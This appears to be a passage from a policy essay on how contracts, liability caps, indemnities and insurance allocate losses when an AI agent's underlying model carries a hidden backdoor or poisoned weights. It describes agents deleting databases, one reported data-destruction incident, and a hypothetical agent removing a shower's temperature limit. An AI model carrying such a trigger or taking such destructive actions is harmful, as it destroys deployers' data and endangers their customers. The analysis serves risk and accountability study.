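| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
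|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | The service matches its documentation | None |
| Most the firm can recover if the supplier was merely careless | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Nothing |
| Outsiders' claims that the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for new terms; no clause on new models | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | None, but anyone who passes on altered files must mark them as changed |
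| Duty in the main document to report a fault found in the model | None | None | None |

OpenAI's duty to announce changes would not cover an update that adds or removes a backdoor, because such an update does not reduce the service's functionality. Anthropic may suspend a service that is at risk, and accepts no liability for what the suspension costs customers. If Anthropic discovered a backdoor and withdrew the model, the customer would have to absorb the cost of the outage. Anthropic also forbids customers to "reverse engineer" the service, which could discourage them from probing the model for triggers.

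Apache 2.0 lets anyone sell a warranty on top of the licence. Red Hat built a large business on supporting free software in a similar way, but its engineers can read and correct the code. A company that guaranteed another developer's model weights could not fully inspect them.

### Ways around the cap

OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but California law governs them for most customers outside Europe, and it does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. A provider that knew about a backdoor and hid it could therefore owe far more than a year's fees, while one that tested carefully and missed it could rely on the cap.

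An ordinary software failure has already led to a dispute over a liability cap. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that the companies' contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, partly because CrowdStrike had allegedly not tested the update properly. A customer would find it much harder to argue gross negligence if the failure came from a backdoor that good tests can miss.

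Both providers also require arbitration instead of a trial, and Anthropic's terms bar customers from joining a class action. If one fault harmed 2,000 firms, each would have to bring its own case and could recover at most a year's fees. Because arbitration is private, a firm that proved the fault might not be able to use the result to warn the others.

### When someone else sues

If the agent leaks customer records, the firm also faces claims from those customers. An indemnity, a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party, could pass that cost to the provider. The standard indemnities from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google instead protect customers from claims that a model's training data or output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright.

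Google Cloud applies this protection automatically through its public terms. Google Cloud's (2026) list of covered services includes Gemini and other models in their "generally available versions". For intellectual property, providers have therefore accepted responsibility for a fault that can begin in their training data. They can estimate this risk, fight the cases with their own lawyers, and reassure large customers who would otherwise hesitate to buy, all of which is harder with backdoors.

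Some indemnities require the customer to protect the provider. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to the customer's application. In the earlier example of the connected shower, a scalded user could sue OpenAI, which could then ask the shower company to pay. The clause has no stated exception for a fault in the model, although a court might read it more narrowly.

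The US government obtained better terms. The version of OpenAI's agreement that it approved on 30 April 2026 drops the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and lifts the liability cap for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence. The basic warranty and the 12-month cap on ordinary financial losses did not change.

Providers also assign responsibility for what agents do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of its agentic features "responsible for actions they take". Users must also set limits and supervise the agent in proportion to the possible consequences. These terms make sense for a user who gives an agent too much access, but they do not distinguish that user from one who set sensible limits and received a faulty model.

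Google Cloud added terms for agentic AI services in April 2025 and a definition of those services in early 2026, according to its change log. In October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud extended its usage restrictions to AI agents, including a ban on using them for high-risk activities.

### Can customers negotiate something better?

*Agentic AI* (February 2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, finds that the customer usually bears the risk of what an agent does, even when it has configured the agent correctly. Contracts commonly exclude the losses that a faulty agent is most likely to cause. The briefing's examples include a coding agent that deletes a database. Contracts also often lack the rights a customer needs after an incident, such as access to logs and the supplier's help with an investigation.

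*Agentic AI*, by the New Zealand law firm Buddle Findlay, points out that most technology contracts assume a person will decide what to do with a system's output. Anthropic likewise makes customers responsible for evaluating outputs before using them. But an agent acts on its own output, so a person may learn of a loss, such as deleted data, only after it has happened.

Clifford Chance thinks customers who spend heavily may be able to negotiate higher liability caps, wider indemnities and rights to audit the supplier. Buyers of standard products may not have that option, although the firm expects suppliers to offer more over time, as suppliers of online software did. Meanwhile, it recommends that customers consider whether to give agents high-stakes decisions at all.

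Low caps have a reasonable purpose. A provider that charges $20,000 cannot easily insure every customer's business, especially when it doesn't know what the agent can reach. Higher caps would also raise prices, so customers who confined their agents would pay for those who did not. And some losses are much cheaper for the customer to prevent. After an agent destroyed data at PocketOS, the company had to rely on a three-month-old backup and rebuild newer records from emails and calendars, according to Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm. A recent backup would have reduced the loss whatever caused the deletion.

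### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should usually fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. When a loss results from giving an agent database access it didn't need, that party is the deployer. When it results from a fault in a closed model's weights, that party is almost certainly the provider, because one repair protects every customer.

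The economist Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that it may not matter which party the law makes bear a loss if bargaining is cheap. Suppose the law puts the loss on the deployer but the provider can prevent it for less. The deployer can then pay the provider to prevent it, and both gain. This works if the parties know about the risk, can reach an agreement without much expense, and can check that the other side keeps to it. In the following invented example, bargaining could fail on all three counts.

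A model used by 2,000 deployers contains a hidden fault. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that something sets it off, in which case it costs every deployer $1 million. The expected loss per year is

0.001 × 2,000 × $1 million = $2 million

The provider could pay $400,000 for an audit that halves the chance of a loss. The audit would save $1 million on average, so it is worth buying.

A deployer that commissioned its own audit would spend $50,000 to reduce its expected loss from $1,000 to $500. The provider also has little reason to pay if its contracts cap liability at $20,000 per customer. The most it could owe is $40 million, so its expected payout is $40,000 a year, and the audit would save it only $20,000. Nobody pays for the audit, although it would prevent damage worth more than twice its cost.

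The cap would have to be at least $400,000 per customer for liability alone to justify the audit for the provider. A cap of 12 months' fees reaches that level only if every customer pays $400,000 a year. The real figures could differ greatly, and the assumption that an audit halves the chance of damage is generous, because current tests are unreliable. But the mismatch would remain whenever the cap is far below the damage.

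### Why the deployers don't simply pay for the audit

The audit would cost each of the 2,000 deployers $200 and save each of them $500. If they tried to share the cost voluntarily, any one of them could refuse to pay and still benefit, because they all use the same model. The provider could avoid this by adding $200 to every deployer's bill. But deployers can't easily tell whether an audit was thorough, and a competing provider that skips it can charge less.

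One very large customer could solve the problem by paying for the audit alone. A bank that would lose more than $800 million from the fault, for example, would gain over $400,000 from the audit. Smaller customers would benefit too, provided they received the same audited model. Large buyers therefore have good reason to demand tests of the weights, instead of negotiating only for a higher cap on their own losses.

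A provider also has a reputation to protect. In the example, liability covers $20,000 of the audit's cost. Protecting its reputation would be worth the remaining $380,000 if the incident would cost the provider at least $760 million in future profits (half of 0.001 × $760 million is $380,000). A loss that large seems quite possible for one of the largest providers if 2,000 databases disappear on the same day. But if the fault struck one firm at a time, customers might blame their own settings or a prompt injection, and the provider's reputation would suffer much less.

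The provider should not have to bear the whole loss either. Suppose each deployer can buy a backup for $200 a year that halves its damage, saving $500 on average. Every deployer should buy one, but they would have less reason to if the provider had to compensate every loss in full. A better contract would make the provider pay a share of the damage that remains after sensible precautions, although the parties would have to agree on what those precautions were.

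### Why insurers fear a shared fault

Insurance can spread a loss that a contract leaves with one firm. It works best when customers' losses are independent, because the insurer can then predict roughly how much it will pay each year. The table compares 2,000 independent faults with the shared fault in the example.

| | Independent faults, one per deployer | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $2 million | $2 million |
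| Most common result in any one year | $1 million or $2 million | Nothing |
| Chance of losing more than $10 million in a year | Less than 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss if the shared fault fires | Does not apply | $2 billion |

An insurer could cover the independent faults with modest reserves, but it would need access to $2 billion to cover the shared fault. If investors wanted 4% a year to put that money at risk, they would charge $80 million, or $40,000 per deployer, to cover an expected loss of $1,000 each. The real price would be lower, though still far above the expected loss, because reinsurers, which insure other insurers, can use the same capital to back unrelated risks such as hurricanes.

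Capital rules may not keep an insurer solvent after a rare fault. The EU requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A 1-in-1,000 event is rarer than that, so an insurer could meet the standard and still fail if the fault occurs.

Insurers can limit their losses from a fault that affects many firms by capping the total they will pay for one event or by covering firms that use different models. Finding such a mix of firms is hard with agents, since nearly all the leading ones run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Two agents from different companies may share a fault without either company knowing.

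Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. The CrowdStrike failure is a precedent for such an event. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages, estimated that the failure directly cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10–20%.

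### The new exclusions

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the data company Verisk, whose optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The broadest one lets an insurer refuse claims under a general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage or harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower one excludes only harms such as defamation. The shower company would normally expect its general liability policy to cover a scalded customer, but under the broad exclusion the insurer could refuse the claim because an AI agent had removed the temperature limit.

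In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an "absolute" exclusion of almost any use or development of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. The law firm Clyde & Co (2026) described insurance markets in the first quarter of 2026 as hardening around AI, meaning that cover becomes narrower or more expensive. But the exclusions are optional, and an older policy that does not mention AI may still pay.

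The wiped database would usually fall under cyber insurance, because standard general liability policies do not treat electronic data as property. Many cyber policies pay after a security breach, and some also pay after an accidental system failure. If the agent used passwords the firm had given it, the insurer could argue that no breach occurred. The firm would then need system failure cover, which often has a lower limit.

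### Does any specialist policy cover the supplier's model?

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy through the Lloyd's of London market. It pays when an AI system performs worse than expected and causes a loss. Such policies could cover a fault inherited from a supplier, because the buyer does not have to show who caused the fault.

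Insurance that pays when an agent's average performance drops is poorly suited to backdoors. Suppose a policy pays if an agent's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. An agent that completes 100,000 tasks correctly and then wipes a database has hardly changed its average, so the policy would not pay. The insured firm would need a policy that covers a single harmful action, and would have to check whether it excludes deliberate tampering by outsiders.

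In 2024, the insurer AXA XL introduced an extension to its cyber policies that expressly covers data poisoning, but it designed the extension for companies that develop their own generative models. The extension might cover a firm that fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples, though it is much less clear that it would cover a firm that only uses a provider's poisoned model.

Even if an insurer pays the firm, the party that could have prevented the loss may not bear it. An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the damage, but it gets only the rights the customer had. In the example, an insurer that paid $1 million could recover at most $20,000 from the provider, so the provider would have no more reason to commission the audit than before.

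### Could insurers set safety standards?

Insurers have improved safety in other industries. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect their customers' boilers, and fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. An insurer gains from every accident it prevents and can reward careful customers with lower premiums. It can also change its requirements faster than a legislature can change the law.

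Some companies want to do the same for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, has published a standard for agents called AIUC-1. The company combines independent testing against the standard with insurance for companies whose agents pass. The market is too young to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

The evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. After a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, so that a password alone was not enough to log in. But the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. Insurers had limited data about which precautions worked, and competition for customers made it hard to insist on strict ones.

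Hidden faults in models would probably be harder for insurers to assess than boilers or passwords. A boiler inspector could enter the factory and look for cracks. An insurer that covers the firm in Version A has no more access to the weights than the firm does, and in Version B the available tests can miss a backdoor. The insurer can check backups, logs and the agent's permissions, so insurance is likely to make deployers more careful long before it makes models safer.

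Insurers receive claims from many firms, so they can spot patterns that no single deployer can. If 30 customers with different harnesses report unexplained deletions with the same model, their insurer may be the first outsider to suspect a fault in the model's weights. To act on that suspicion, the insurer would need a provider willing to investigate and policies that require firms to record the model version and preserve their logs.
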